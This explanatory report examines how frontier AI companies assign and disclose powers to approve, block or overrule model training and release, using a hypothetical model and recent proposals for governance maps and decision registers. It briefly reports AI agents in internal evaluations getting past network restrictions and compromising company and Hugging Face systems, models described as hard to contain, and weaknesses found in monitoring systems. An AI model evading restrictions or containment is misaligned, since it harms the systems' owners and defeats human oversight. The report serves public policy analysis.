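# Public Disclosure of How AI Companies Decide on Developing and Releasing Models

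## Who makes the decisions at an AI company, and where is that written down?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier AI models, which are models at or near the highest level of capability when they are built. These companies largely decide for themselves when to train a new model, whether to use it internally, and whether to release it to outsiders. Governments have begun to regulate parts of this process, but people inside each company still make the decisions, and their powers differ. For example, a researcher may be free to object to a release that only the chief executive can approve and only the board of directors can undo.

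Powers of this kind are called decision rights, and any document that assigns or limits them is a governance document. Governance documents include a company's founding charter and the safety policy on its website. Not all of these documents are public, and only some legally bind the company.

### Shareholders, directors, officers and committees

Most of the background is ordinary company law. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, so their default rules come from the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*. Both are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests, but the companies have the same kinds of decision-makers as other corporations.

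Shareholders own the company and elect its directors, normally at an annual meeting. The holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director with or without cause. Shareholders also vote on changes to the company's charter and on some major transactions. The law textbook Open Casebook stresses that they cannot run the business, because so many people assume they can. An investor with a tenth of the shares, for example, cannot, as a shareholder, order the company to cancel a release.

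Shareholders' voting power need not be proportional to the money they invest. A Delaware company's charter may give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and only that class can then remove them without cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board.

The directors, acting together as the board, manage the business or direct those who do. Unless the company's documents require a larger vote, a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting can decide for the company. Delaware law defers to the business judgment of directors who act loyally and carefully, according to the state's guide, Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*.

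A board meets only occasionally, so it delegates most decisions to officers, meaning the chief executive and other senior managers. Their titles and duties appear in the bylaws or in board resolutions. An officer's authority remains subject to the board's unless the charter provides otherwise. The law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, so whoever writes the safety briefing influences the board's decision without having a vote.

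A committee of the board consists of directors and can exercise nearly all the board's powers, within the limits the board or the bylaws set. It cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that the statute reserves for shareholders. A company may also call a group of employees a "safety committee", but that group has only the authority that management or the board has given it, which may be limited to giving advice.

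### One model, five decisions

Suppose a Delaware company plans a model called Heron. Four powers matter at each stage of the model's life: the powers to recommend, approve, block and overrule. Someone who recommends presents evidence and an opinion to a person who is free to ignore both. Nothing proceeds without the approver's consent, but someone with the power to block can stop the work even when the approver wants to go ahead. Someone with the power to overrule can set aside another person's approval or block.

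Companies' descriptions of their own procedures easily blur the power to recommend stopping a system with the power to stop it. In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls frontier AI, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask who inside a company can stop a system, and they don't count people who can only recommend stopping or request a delay. By that test, "our safety team reviews every model" describes only a power to recommend, unless the company also says what happens when the team objects.

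The table gives one plausible arrangement for Heron. Real companies differ, and no law imposes this one.

| Decision | Recommends | Approves | Can block | Can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Research and finance staff | Chief executive | Board, through the budget | Shareholders, only by replacing directors |
| Use Heron internally | Safety team | Head of research | Chief safety officer | Chief executive |
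| Release Heron | Safety and product teams | Chief executive | Board safety committee | Full board |
| Restrict or withdraw Heron | Security staff | Head of security | Nobody in the first hours | Chief executive, with the safety committee's consent |
| Change the safety framework | Policy staff | Board | An investor or trust with a consent right | Shareholders, only by replacing directors |

The first decision is whether to train Heron. The model cannot be tested before it is trained, so anyone who wants to block the run has to argue from forecasts and the behaviour of earlier models. The board may well see the proposal as a funding request, with safety covered in an appendix. Smaller decisions follow during training, and Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a release as the last of potentially hundreds. Their examples of earlier ones include which evaluations staff run and which incidents they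 class as minor. By the time the chief executive considers releasing Heron, such choices may have largely determined the outcome.

Internal use is harder to see from outside. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. This involves no customer or launch, so a head of research could give staff access to a new model without any public event. Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of this step "appears absent", but they also acknowledged a large gap in public information, so their remark is best read as a description of what outsiders can see. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) repeats that far less is known about internal deployment decisions than about releases, but it relies on Stix and colleagues for this point and so adds little independent evidence.

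AI agents can still cause harm at this stage. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The power to block an activity is of little use to someone who doesn't yet know about the problem.

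Outsiders know most about the decision to release a model. The company usually decides not only whether to release it, but also who gets access and with which safeguards. At Heron, the board's safety committee can block a release. How durable that power is depends on the document that grants it. If a board resolution created the committee, the full board can ordinarily take the power back by passing another resolution.

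If Heron starts helping users break into computer systems, the company needs someone who can cut off access at once, without convening a meeting. The power to restore access matters just as much, because a chief executive who can switch Heron back on within the hour can in effect overrule the stop. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it no longer controls the copies, so a veto only works if someone uses it before release.

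The last decision is whether to change the rules. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for, which safeguards those risks require and who decides. Suppose the model Heron fails a test and the framework forbids its release. If the chief executive can amend the framework alone, they can permit the release without overruling anyone. So a description of who approves releases is incomplete unless it also covers who can change the framework.

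### Where the powers appear

The certificate of incorporation, or charter, ranks highest among the company's own documents. Every Delaware company files one with the state, which keeps it permanently as a public record. The certificate binds the company and may contain any lawful provision that creates or limits the powers of directors and shareholders. A company could therefore use it to require a particular committee's consent before any model goes on sale. Removing that clause would normally take a board resolution and then a majority of the outstanding voting shares, and the amended text would also be public. A provision may depend on facts outside the certificate, including a decision by another person or body, so a reader may need a second document to understand it.

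A company's bylaws cover matters such as meetings, officers and committees, and they bind the company except where they conflict with the certificate of incorporation or the law. Shareholders can amend them, and so can the directors if the certificate allows it. The company does not file its bylaws with the state, so a private company's bylaws may never become public.

A section of the Delaware Code lets a shareholder with a proper purpose demand to inspect a company's bylaws, the minutes of board and committee meetings, and the materials that directors received before they acted. The demand must be specific and made under oath, and the company may redact unrelated passages and require confidentiality. The section gives no equivalent right to members of the public, such as journalists or customers.

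Shareholder agreements are contracts that can restrict a company's daily business. A Delaware company may promise its shareholders that it will not take certain actions, or that it will first get the consent of named people or bodies. An investor could in principle hold a veto over Heron's release through such an agreement. The promise binds the company provided it does not contradict the certificate. Normally only the parties see the text, though other shareholders can ask to inspect it.

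A trust agreement binds the trustees and anyone else who has signed it. It may specify who chooses the trustees, how they vote their shares and who can change the agreement. In a voting trust, shareholders transfer their shares to trustees who vote on their behalf. Delaware requires the company to keep a copy of the voting trust agreement open to its shareholders and the trust's beneficiaries, but that rule doesn't extend access to the general public.

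A committee charter sets out what a board committee may do. It has legal effect inside the company because a committee has only the powers that the board or the bylaws give it, but the board that adopted the charter can usually rewrite it. Private companies don't have to publish their charters, while listed companies have less choice for some committees. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both require an audit committee charter, as the law firm Cooley's *Audit Committee Disclosure* explains, and the company must post it online or send it to shareholders at least every three years. The federal rule, in the eCFR's *Corporate governance* section, covers the charters of audit, nominating and compensation committees but does not mention safety committees. A listed AI company must describe the board's role in overseeing risk, but it could do so in a paragraph without publishing the charter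 of the only committee that can stop a model.

Safety frameworks are written to be public and are the obvious place for most readers to look. By default, a framework is company policy. Management or the board can change it, and it gives outsiders no right to sue if the company doesn't follow it. Statutes have begun to make frameworks enforceable. California's SB 53, for example, lets the state seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework.

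A system card, the report that accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards, is also public. It may record that a committee approved the release, but it does not give the committee the power to approve it. It binds the company only loosely, in that false statements in it can have legal consequences. A model that is never released outside the company may never have a public card.

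A company publishes a prospectus when it prepares to sell shares to the public, and it is legally liable for material falsehoods in it. The prospectus describes powers that other documents create, so its attachments are often more useful. Under the exhibit rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), a company that files the usual registration form, the S-1, must attach its certificate, its bylaws, any voting trust agreement and its material contracts. A stock market listing can therefore reveal, all at once, documents that only insiders had seen. However, the rules exist to help investors decide whether to buy, and the company may leave out schedules that do not bear on that decision, even if they would interest someone who wants to know who can stop Heron.

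### Governance disclosure and capability disclosure

Companies already publish a good deal about their models, which is easily mistaken for openness about decisions. Capability disclosure covers what a model can do, for example that Heron finds software flaws faster than a professional or fails at planning laboratory work. Governance disclosure covers who decides what happens next and by what procedure. A reader could finish a two-hundred-page system card on a model's capabilities without learning whether anybody could have refused its release.

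*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) sorts information about internally deployed models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each. It covers both public documents, such as system cards, and private reports to regulators, so information too sensitive to publish may still belong in a private report.

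The usual reasons for secrecy apply less to governance than to test results. Detailed test results may help a rival or an attacker, but the name of the person who can halt a training run is of little use to either. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue on these grounds that a company could publish its governance arrangements without waiting for its competitors to do the same. They concede that this would bring some administrative burden and some harm to the company's reputation.

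Their argument works best for standing rules. Records of particular decisions mix the two kinds of information. A company that reports "the safety committee blocked a training run in March" also tells its rivals that it had planned a run, and perhaps that an earlier model had alarmed someone. Publishing the committee's membership and powers doesn't reveal such details.

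## Why does it matter whether governance documents are public?

The case for publishing governance documents depends on what outsiders could do with them and whether outsiders already get the same information in some other way. If a company has good rules about who may stop a model's development or release, its staff would know those rules even if they were never published, and might follow them just as carefully.

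### What outsiders hear now

Much of what outsiders know comes from journalists' sources and from people who resign. Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe that these models can be safely released. The sources say the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also say staff are debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally, and whether to train new ones at all.

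Employees also told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it may hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. In the replies Mills reports, neither company said who would decide to hold a model back or who could overrule that person. The employees are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many colleagues share their view or whether any committee has considered it.

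A decision to keep a model internal may leave no public trace. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects such decisions to become more common because a release takes work on safeguards, interfaces, cloud partnerships and legal review, which slows development of the next model. He thinks internal use is the more dangerous choice, since a company that doesn't trust a model with the public would be trusting it to build its successor. His argument is about incentives and isn't evidence of what either company has decided.

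Some information about unreleased models does become public. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic published a report in August 2026 describing an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and data generation and which it had no plans to release. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* uses a chart from the evaluation organisation METR to estimate how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones. But people can know that a model exists without knowing who decided to keep it in-house or whether anyone objected.

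Resignations reveal even less about procedure. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Fortune's coverage (2026) included the remark that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." The public learned that insiders were worried, but not what power they had to act on their concerns.

### What a published rule makes possible

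Publishing governance documents could help outsiders predict what a company will do. In the hypothetical case of Heron, a board safety committee can block the model's release, and only the full board can then permit it. A regulator, or a hospital that plans to buy Heron, could use that rule to work out what is likely to happen if the model fails a test.

The more discretion a published rule leaves a company, the less it helps readers predict the company's decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic, meanwhile, said its most capable models needed no pause as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Readers could compare the companies' reasons because both had stated them. But to predict either decision,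 readers would have needed to know beforehand which findings cause a delay and who judges them.

Publishing governance documents is most clearly useful for showing when a rule changes. Anyone can compare two dated texts without trusting the company or knowing anyone inside it. If Heron's developer published the committee's charter and later deleted the committee's power to block a release, readers would see the deletion. Companies have reasons to loosen their rules. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes intensifying competition and executives' fear that restraint means losing the lead.

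From January 2027, New York will require developers to publish any material change to their safety framework within 30 days, with a justification (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*). A change to a committee charter or trust agreement could still go unannounced if the framework doesn't describe the committee's or trust's powers. Comparing versions of these documents also won't show whether staff still follow the rules in them.

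A published rule can also identify who must answer for a decision, but only if it is specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored frameworks partly on whether the company reports its governance structure externally. One framework received 25% on this criterion. It set out three stages ("plan; evaluate and mitigate; and decide") and mentioned a centralised review involving senior decision-makers, but gave too little detail on which bodies took part, so a journalist would not know whom to question about a release.

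Finally, the documents help outsiders judge whether a claimed constraint is real. Suppose Heron's developer advertises an independent committee that can stop any release. Its governance documents might show that the chief executive appoints the members and can dismiss them at will, which would make the constraint weak. If the documents show no such flaw, the reader learns less, because the committee may still never meet or may be afraid to object. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore treat a power to stop a system as only a claim until someone has used or tested it.

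### Answerability and accountability

Answerability is the obligation to explain and justify a decision. Accountability also requires that an inadequate explanation can have consequences, such as a penalty, a dismissal, a correction, or a change in how the company works.

If Heron's chief executive releases the model over the safety team's objection, and the company publishes the override with a name and reasons, the chief executive has to explain the decision. But nothing else follows if the board is loyal, no regulator has jurisdiction and customers keep buying. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw this distinction between explaining a decision and facing consequences for it from research on public accountability. They write that naming the person serves no real purpose if the record can change nothing.

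Publication contributes to accountability when somebody already has the power to impose a consequence but lacks the information to use it, though it can't supply that power. Shareholders can replace directors, a state can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, and a customer can cancel a contract, but each first has to find out what happened.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also listed transparency legislation among measures that "are not enough", though they had seemed to be all that was possible (*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, 2026). Five months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws on risk assessment, audits, evaluators based inside the companies and the pace of development. He still thinks that sharing risk analyses with the public improves oversight. He also says that a responsible practice can influence other companies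 without a law, because people who join Anthropic for that practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. His evidence is his own recruiting experience, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

### If good intentions erode anyway

All this assumes that a company's rules influence what it does. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" to describe how public companies tend to shed their social commitments over time. They imagine a company that gives up some profit to avoid doing harm. A bidder who plans to drop this restraint offers to buy the shares at a higher price. Shareholders who dislike the harm may sell anyway, because a single small holding won't decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep control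 therefore drop the restraint first. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value.

The usual remedies shield the board from shareholders, for example through special voting shares or control by a foundation. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic used these protections against the wrong people. AI startups need scarce researchers and enormous computing power, and because they are short of cash, they pay for both partly with equity. The chapter calls the staff and suppliers who receive this equity "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any shareholder, and they can also cripple the company by leaving.

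Its main evidence is OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, when the nonprofit board fired Sam Altman as chief executive and rehired him within days. Employees had threatened to quit, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, had promised them jobs. The employees had a lot of money at stake because a share sale three months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

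The chapter describes its account of motives as speculative, and one crisis at one company can't establish a general tendency. Employees may have backed Altman out of loyalty, or because they distrusted the board's reasons. Mills's report also fits the theory poorly. The employees in it worry that profit will take priority, so holding equity evidently doesn't determine what staff want. On the other hand, the chapter was about private companies, and Anthropic has since listed on the stock market, where the shareholder pressure that worried Hart and Zingales is stronger.

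If the argument is right, publishing formal rules alone would achieve little and might mislead. Someone who had read OpenAI's rules in October 2023 would have expected the board to prevail. Outsiders would also need to know who holds equity, which suppliers could halt the company's work, and how often decision-makers have overridden objections. Records from several years would be more useful than a single one because a company's practices drift gradually. They could show, for example, that Heron's safety team won most of its disputes in one year and almost none two years later, even though nobody had amended a document.

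Disclosure would also support the chapter's proposed remedies. It suggests giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals, and selling cheap debt that converts into equity if the founders abandon their mission. Both require someone to judge whether the company has kept its commitments, and investors in the debt would want to see the evidence. The chapter acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, that some harms may appear long after the shares have vested, and that few investors may want the debt.

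However, disclosing a commitment cannot make anyone want to enforce it. Anthropic had not published the agreement behind its Long-Term Benefit Trust when the chapter appeared, but its lawyers said that the company and large enough groups of shareholders could sue to enforce it. The chapter points out that shareholders would be unlikely to sue trustees for permitting something unsafe but profitable. It concludes that citizens who see a serious threat from AI should not leave the problem to private arrangements. On this view, the most important readers of governance documents are legislators and regulators, who can act on what they learn.

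### Objections that mainly concern technical detail

Publishing information about safeguards can help attackers. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of a company's monitoring systems, or of the tests it runs on them, could expose weaknesses. They propose that companies publish summaries or redacted versions and give the full documents to trusted third parties over secure channels.

Publishing governance information also carries some security risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that listing who holds which powers shows people whom to pressure, and a criminal who wants Heron switched back on would learn whose account to steal. Directors and chief executives are already public figures, though, and a company can reduce the risk by publishing an office and its powers while keeping access credentials and emergency procedures private.

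Trade secrets raise a similar issue. If a company disclosed how much computing power it devotes to internal models, its rivals would learn about its strategy and might speed up in response. Charnock and colleagues suggest delaying publication and giving approximate figures. A list of who approves releases contains no such sensitive information, but an investor agreement may include prices and other terms that the company could reasonably redact.

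Companies cannot always keep even technical information secret. xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to describe their training data, but in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it, reasoning that consumers could use the descriptions to assess a model's quality. Pao and colleagues note that the ruling did not settle the merits of the case and that xAI was appealing.

### Objections that apply to governance

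Publishing governance documents can expose a company to lawsuits. Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, warn that plaintiffs can compare each published record with everything else the company has said. Their main example is Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, but the company publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Investors sued, and in 2025 a court let key claims proceed after comparing Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record. The court also held that investors could sue over the phrase "Level 4 autonomy", which has a technical definition, but not over "fully driverless".

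Companies may well conclude that vague statements are safer. Pao and colleagues recommend plain, nontechnical language and caution with words such as "all" and "every", and they observe that courts often treat general statements about responsible governance as puffery. A company is therefore safer saying "Our board takes safety seriously" than "the safety committee can block any release", although outsiders learn something only from the second statement.

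The reply is that these lawsuits target false or misleading statements, so a company that describes its procedure accurately and keeps the description up to date faces much less legal risk. A company that says little can still be sued. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies in its opening paragraph on news reports of incidents involving AI agents. Still, accurate descriptions take effort to maintain, and a company that publishes them voluntarily takes on a risk that its vaguer competitors avoid. Requiring all of these companies by law to publish such descriptions would remove that disadvantage.

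Naming individuals exposes them to pressure from the public, and possibly from colleagues and investors. It can also distort their judgement, because a named executive may choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They would publish the name of the person who decides but show the names of objectors only to an independent supervisor, so that junior staff can object without suffering for it. This seems fair, since senior executives are paid to take responsibility. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also judge decisions by the information available at the time rather than by their outcomes, but they concede that some of the distortion would remain.

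Disclosure may also make internal debate less candid. People who expect their words to become public write less down, and Charnock and colleagues add that a company may avoid examining its own practices in case it has to disclose what it finds. They propose letting third parties conduct reviews in confidence. That protects candour, but outsiders then have to trust the reviewers.

The problem is smaller for standing rules than for records of particular decisions. Dissent can also reach people with power without becoming public. Connecticut, for instance, now requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of anonymised internal reports about catastrophic risk. And secrecy hasn't kept internal debate private, as Mills's two dozen sources show.

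The hardest objection to answer is that companies will write documents for show. Organisations often adopt formal structures that make them look legitimate while carrying on as before, and Rosenbacke and colleagues expect much of what AI companies publish to be "fluent, plausible and impossible to check". Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they stand to gain from demand for better records. Governance information is especially vulnerable to this problem because outsiders can rerun many tests on a released model but can't repeat a committee meeting to check a company's account of it. Disclosure also lets a company with mediocre procedures point to a competitor whose procedures look worse.

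Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later use the written record against them. That may deter lies, but not vagueness. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore ask for statements that somebody could prove false, such as the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. They would rather see a company admit that it has not yet stopped anything than describe its process. Few companies are likely to volunteer such statements, because they are also the most likely to be useful in a lawsuit.

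## What should a company disclose about who can approve or stop a model?

Two proposals from 2026 try to specify what a checkable disclosure would contain. Rosenbacke and colleagues start from the people who hold power over a model, while Charnock and colleagues start from the models a company uses internally. The two proposals fit together fairly well, and rules that British banks already follow cover some of what they leave out.

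### Three questions and four requirements

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every company that builds frontier models to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the company can stop a model's training or use, and who answers for a decision to go ahead?
2. Who outside the company checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI helps to build new AI faster than anyone can check it?

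In each answer, a company must name a person, give the date the arrangement took effect, provide a number that someone else could measure, and describe a stop that somebody has used or has tested while an independent observer watched. A company that has never used or tested a stop can say so. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish anything less as a non-answer and name the company.

Suppose Heron's developer writes: "Our board safety committee has the authority to halt any release." This meets none of the four requirements. A better answer might be: "Since 1 February 2026, Maria Lindqvist, who chairs the board safety committee, has been able to block any release. The committee has reviewed 12 decisions, changed three and stopped none. In June, staff rehearsed a block while an outside evaluator watched." The second version is worth reading because a former employee could contradict almost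 every part of it if it were false.

An answer can meet the requirements even if the arrangement it describes is bad, as long as outsiders can check it. For example, a company would meet them by truthfully reporting that only its chief executive can stop a release, that this has been the case since 2021, and that the chief executive has approved all 30 models so far and never tested a stop. Readers would learn something important about the company from that answer.

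### The governance map

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a "governance map" that lists who holds each power over a model, who can override them, and which body must be told about an override. They apply it to starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated capability level, and letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. A company can publish such a map without anyone else's agreement. Giving an outsider the power to stop one of these actions would require a contract, and they think only a law would make that power last.

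A map of only these three actions is too narrow because it would leave out a chief executive's power to restore access to a withdrawn model or rewrite the safety framework that forbids its release.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of what a map should cover. They read companies' published frameworks, along with related documents and laws, as if they were the design of a control system. They found four powers with no named holder: setting access rules, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. The documents also named someone who could expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it.

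Their developer is a composite of several companies' documents, so these gaps don't describe any one company. Carlucci and colleagues add that the companies may have assigned these powers without disclosing who holds them, and that other analysts might find different gaps. Even so, their work suggests that wherever a map names someone who can expand a model's use, it should also name someone who can cut it back.

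British banks, larger insurers and some other financial firms already have to keep a similar document. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates these firms, sets out the rules in *SYSC 25 Senior managers and certification regime*, a chapter of its handbook. Each firm's "management responsibilities map" must name its board members and senior managers and show their responsibilities and reporting lines. It must also list the matters reserved for the board and include the terms of reference of the board's committees. If several people share certain key responsibilities, the firm must explain why. The map should show that every responsibility has an owner, and it must be a single document, though a small firm's may fit on one sheet. Insurers must keep old versions for six or ten years and give them to the regulator on request.

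This precedent shows that companies can write such maps and keep them up to date. But the chapter only requires companies to have a map ready for the regulator, so the precedent is not evidence of what happens when they publish their maps.

### The decision register

A governance map describes standing powers, while a decision register contains dated records of how people used them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the company to open each record before acting. The record covers who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards.

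Someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the model going ahead has to challenge the plan before the company decides. If staff log an objection afterwards, the record shows only that somebody heard it, not that it could have changed the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* likewise scores companies on whether they designate people to advise and challenge management on risk.

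The register also covers AI agents that keep running on standing instructions, because the person who set one up may have moved to another job. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date.

The hard part is deciding what to record. Rosenbacke and colleagues want to include the smaller decisions that lead up to a release. Recording each one in full would take a lot of work, so a company would need a threshold. Whoever set the threshold would control what the register contained, so the threshold should be public too.

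The full version of these records would go to a supervisor, which Rosenbacke and colleagues define as an independent team inside the company that can halt certain actions and that the company does not pay directly and cannot dismiss. The public would get a summary. The company could leave details out of the summary if it said why and for how long, but it could not hide that a record exists.

### A worked example: releasing Heron against a reviewer's advice

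The table shows how a fictional record might look in both versions. The public column follows Rosenbacke and colleagues' description of a summary.

| Stage | Full record | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Release Heron to 200 business customers on 9 March | Release Heron to a limited group of customers on 9 March |
| Evidence | Tom Adeyemi's evaluation team: Heron found usable flaws in 11 of 40 test systems. Safeguards stopped 96% of harmful requests. Testing lasted 9 of the planned 21 days. | Withheld until 9 September for security reasons |
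| Challenge | Priya Nair, safety reviewer, 4 March: nine days is too short to find ways around the safeguards. Finish the planned tests first. | A reviewer opposed the release before the decision |
| Decision | Daniel Moss, chief executive, approved the release. Written reply to Nair: there are few customers, and monitoring will catch misuse. The board safety committee discussed the objection and did not block the release. | Daniel Moss, chief executive, overrode the objection |
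| Reversibility | Staff can cut off access within an hour but cannot undo harm already done | Not included |
| Outcome | On 25 March a customer got past the safeguards. Staff suspended access for two days and fixed the fault. Nair remains in her post. | The company suspended access for two days in March |

The supervisor learns that the company skipped 12 days of planned testing and that Nair had warned of the kind of failure that followed. The supervisor would naturally ask next who shortened the tests, since that decision may have mattered more than the decision to release the model and perhaps should have been recorded separately.

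The supervisor also has to judge whether Moss decided well. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask whether he disclosed the evidence, acknowledged the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. Moss seems to do reasonably well on these points. But a written reply can still be bad, so somebody has to judge whether monitoring was an adequate substitute for 12 days of tests.

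The public learns that the chief executive overrode a reviewer and that the company later suspended access, but not whether the two events are connected. Some readers will assume that the reviewer predicted the problem. She did in this case, but they would assume the same if she had objected to something unrelated. Adding a line such as "the objection concerned the length of testing" would help a great deal. It would be of little use to an attacker, though in a small safety team it might let colleagues guess who had objected.

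A reader who also had the governance map would know that the safety committee could have blocked the release, and could ask what the committee did and why the summary doesn't mention it.

This arrangement relies on a supervisor who doesn't yet exist. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that, as far as they can see, no frontier AI company has described who outside the company can stop anything. A company that adopted the register today would publish the summary and keep the full record to itself. Until someone independent can read the full record, the public summary needs to include more than Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, including the subject of each objection and whether the decision-maker answered it.

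### Two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues' third question is about speed. They want companies to publish two durations for each new generation of model. "Time to build" runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. "Time to check" is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents were set in advance. They call it checking because a review can be finished, whereas nobody may ever fully understand the model.

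Suppose Heron took 200 days to build and 40 to check, and its successor took 90 days to build and 60 to check. Checking time has risen from a fifth of building time to two-thirds, which suggests that the reviewers are under growing pressure. It doesn't show that either model is unsafe, since a review's length doesn't determine its quality. The point at which checking takes as long as building isn't a natural danger threshold either.

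The bigger concern is "review debt", Rosenbacke and colleagues' term for what builds up when a company trains or deploys a new model before resolving important questions about the last one. So they want each company to publish a completion rule alongside the clocks. For example, Heron's developer might promise not to start training a successor until staff have explained how the customer got past the safeguards in March.

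A company can publish a rule for when it must pause without waiting for others to do the same, but its competitors could continue while it paused. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose making the pause binding only once a set number of companies have signed the same contract. Until then, a company that broke its own rule would have to publicly explain why.

Their main example of a delay worth measuring is the roughly two months OpenAI took to understand its agents' unauthorised traffic. They accept that one case can't establish how long checking should take.

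The clocks also depend on each model having a clear beginning. Charnock and colleagues point out that internal systems can change continuously through further training and redeployment, often with no obvious time to report. Heron's developer might be able to defend several start dates months apart. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest timing each stage separately, from the first training run onwards, so that a company can't quietly start the clock late.

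### What Charnock and colleagues ask about internal use

Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it performs "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can also use it. A company therefore couldn't avoid reporting on Heron's internal work by releasing Heron.

Their questions fall into four categories. The ones about capabilities include how internal models differ from public ones and how they score on relevant benchmarks. The answers help outsiders judge how fast AI is progressing, but may reveal a company's research strategy to its rivals.

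The requested disclosures about usage cover what tasks the models do, how long they run without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. This information gives outsiders an idea of how much damage an accident could do. It may also expose proprietary methods or show that humans review very little.

The questions on safety mitigations cover which safeguards are in place and how staff have tested them. Outsiders can find weaknesses that the company missed. For example, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But publishing such details could help a misbehaving model as well as an outside attacker.

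The governance category has five questions:

- Which uses of internal models does the company prohibit?
- What rules and reporting channels apply to staff?
- Which worrying model behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them?
- How does it review and update its practices?
- Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior are they?

Charnock and colleagues give a reason for each. A list of prohibited uses shows whether the company has thought about dangers such as a model altering its own weights. Access figures show how exposed the company is to a rogue employee and how few people control its most powerful systems. Reporting channels show whether staff can raise a concern. Regular reviews matter because the models keep changing.

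They see embarrassment as the main risk of answering these questions. They concede that reporting the details in confidence won't protect a company if its regulator finds its practices inadequate, but a regulator ought to be able to find out when they are.

Heron's developer could answer all five questions without naming who approves internal use or who can stop it. The question about planned responses comes closest to requiring this, but an answer like "we would pause the model" doesn't identify who would pause it.

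Charnock and colleagues also pick four priority disclosures that offer a large benefit for little burden or risk. Only one, on monitored behaviours and planned responses, comes from the governance category. By the same test, the list should also have included the name of the person who can stop an internal deployment.

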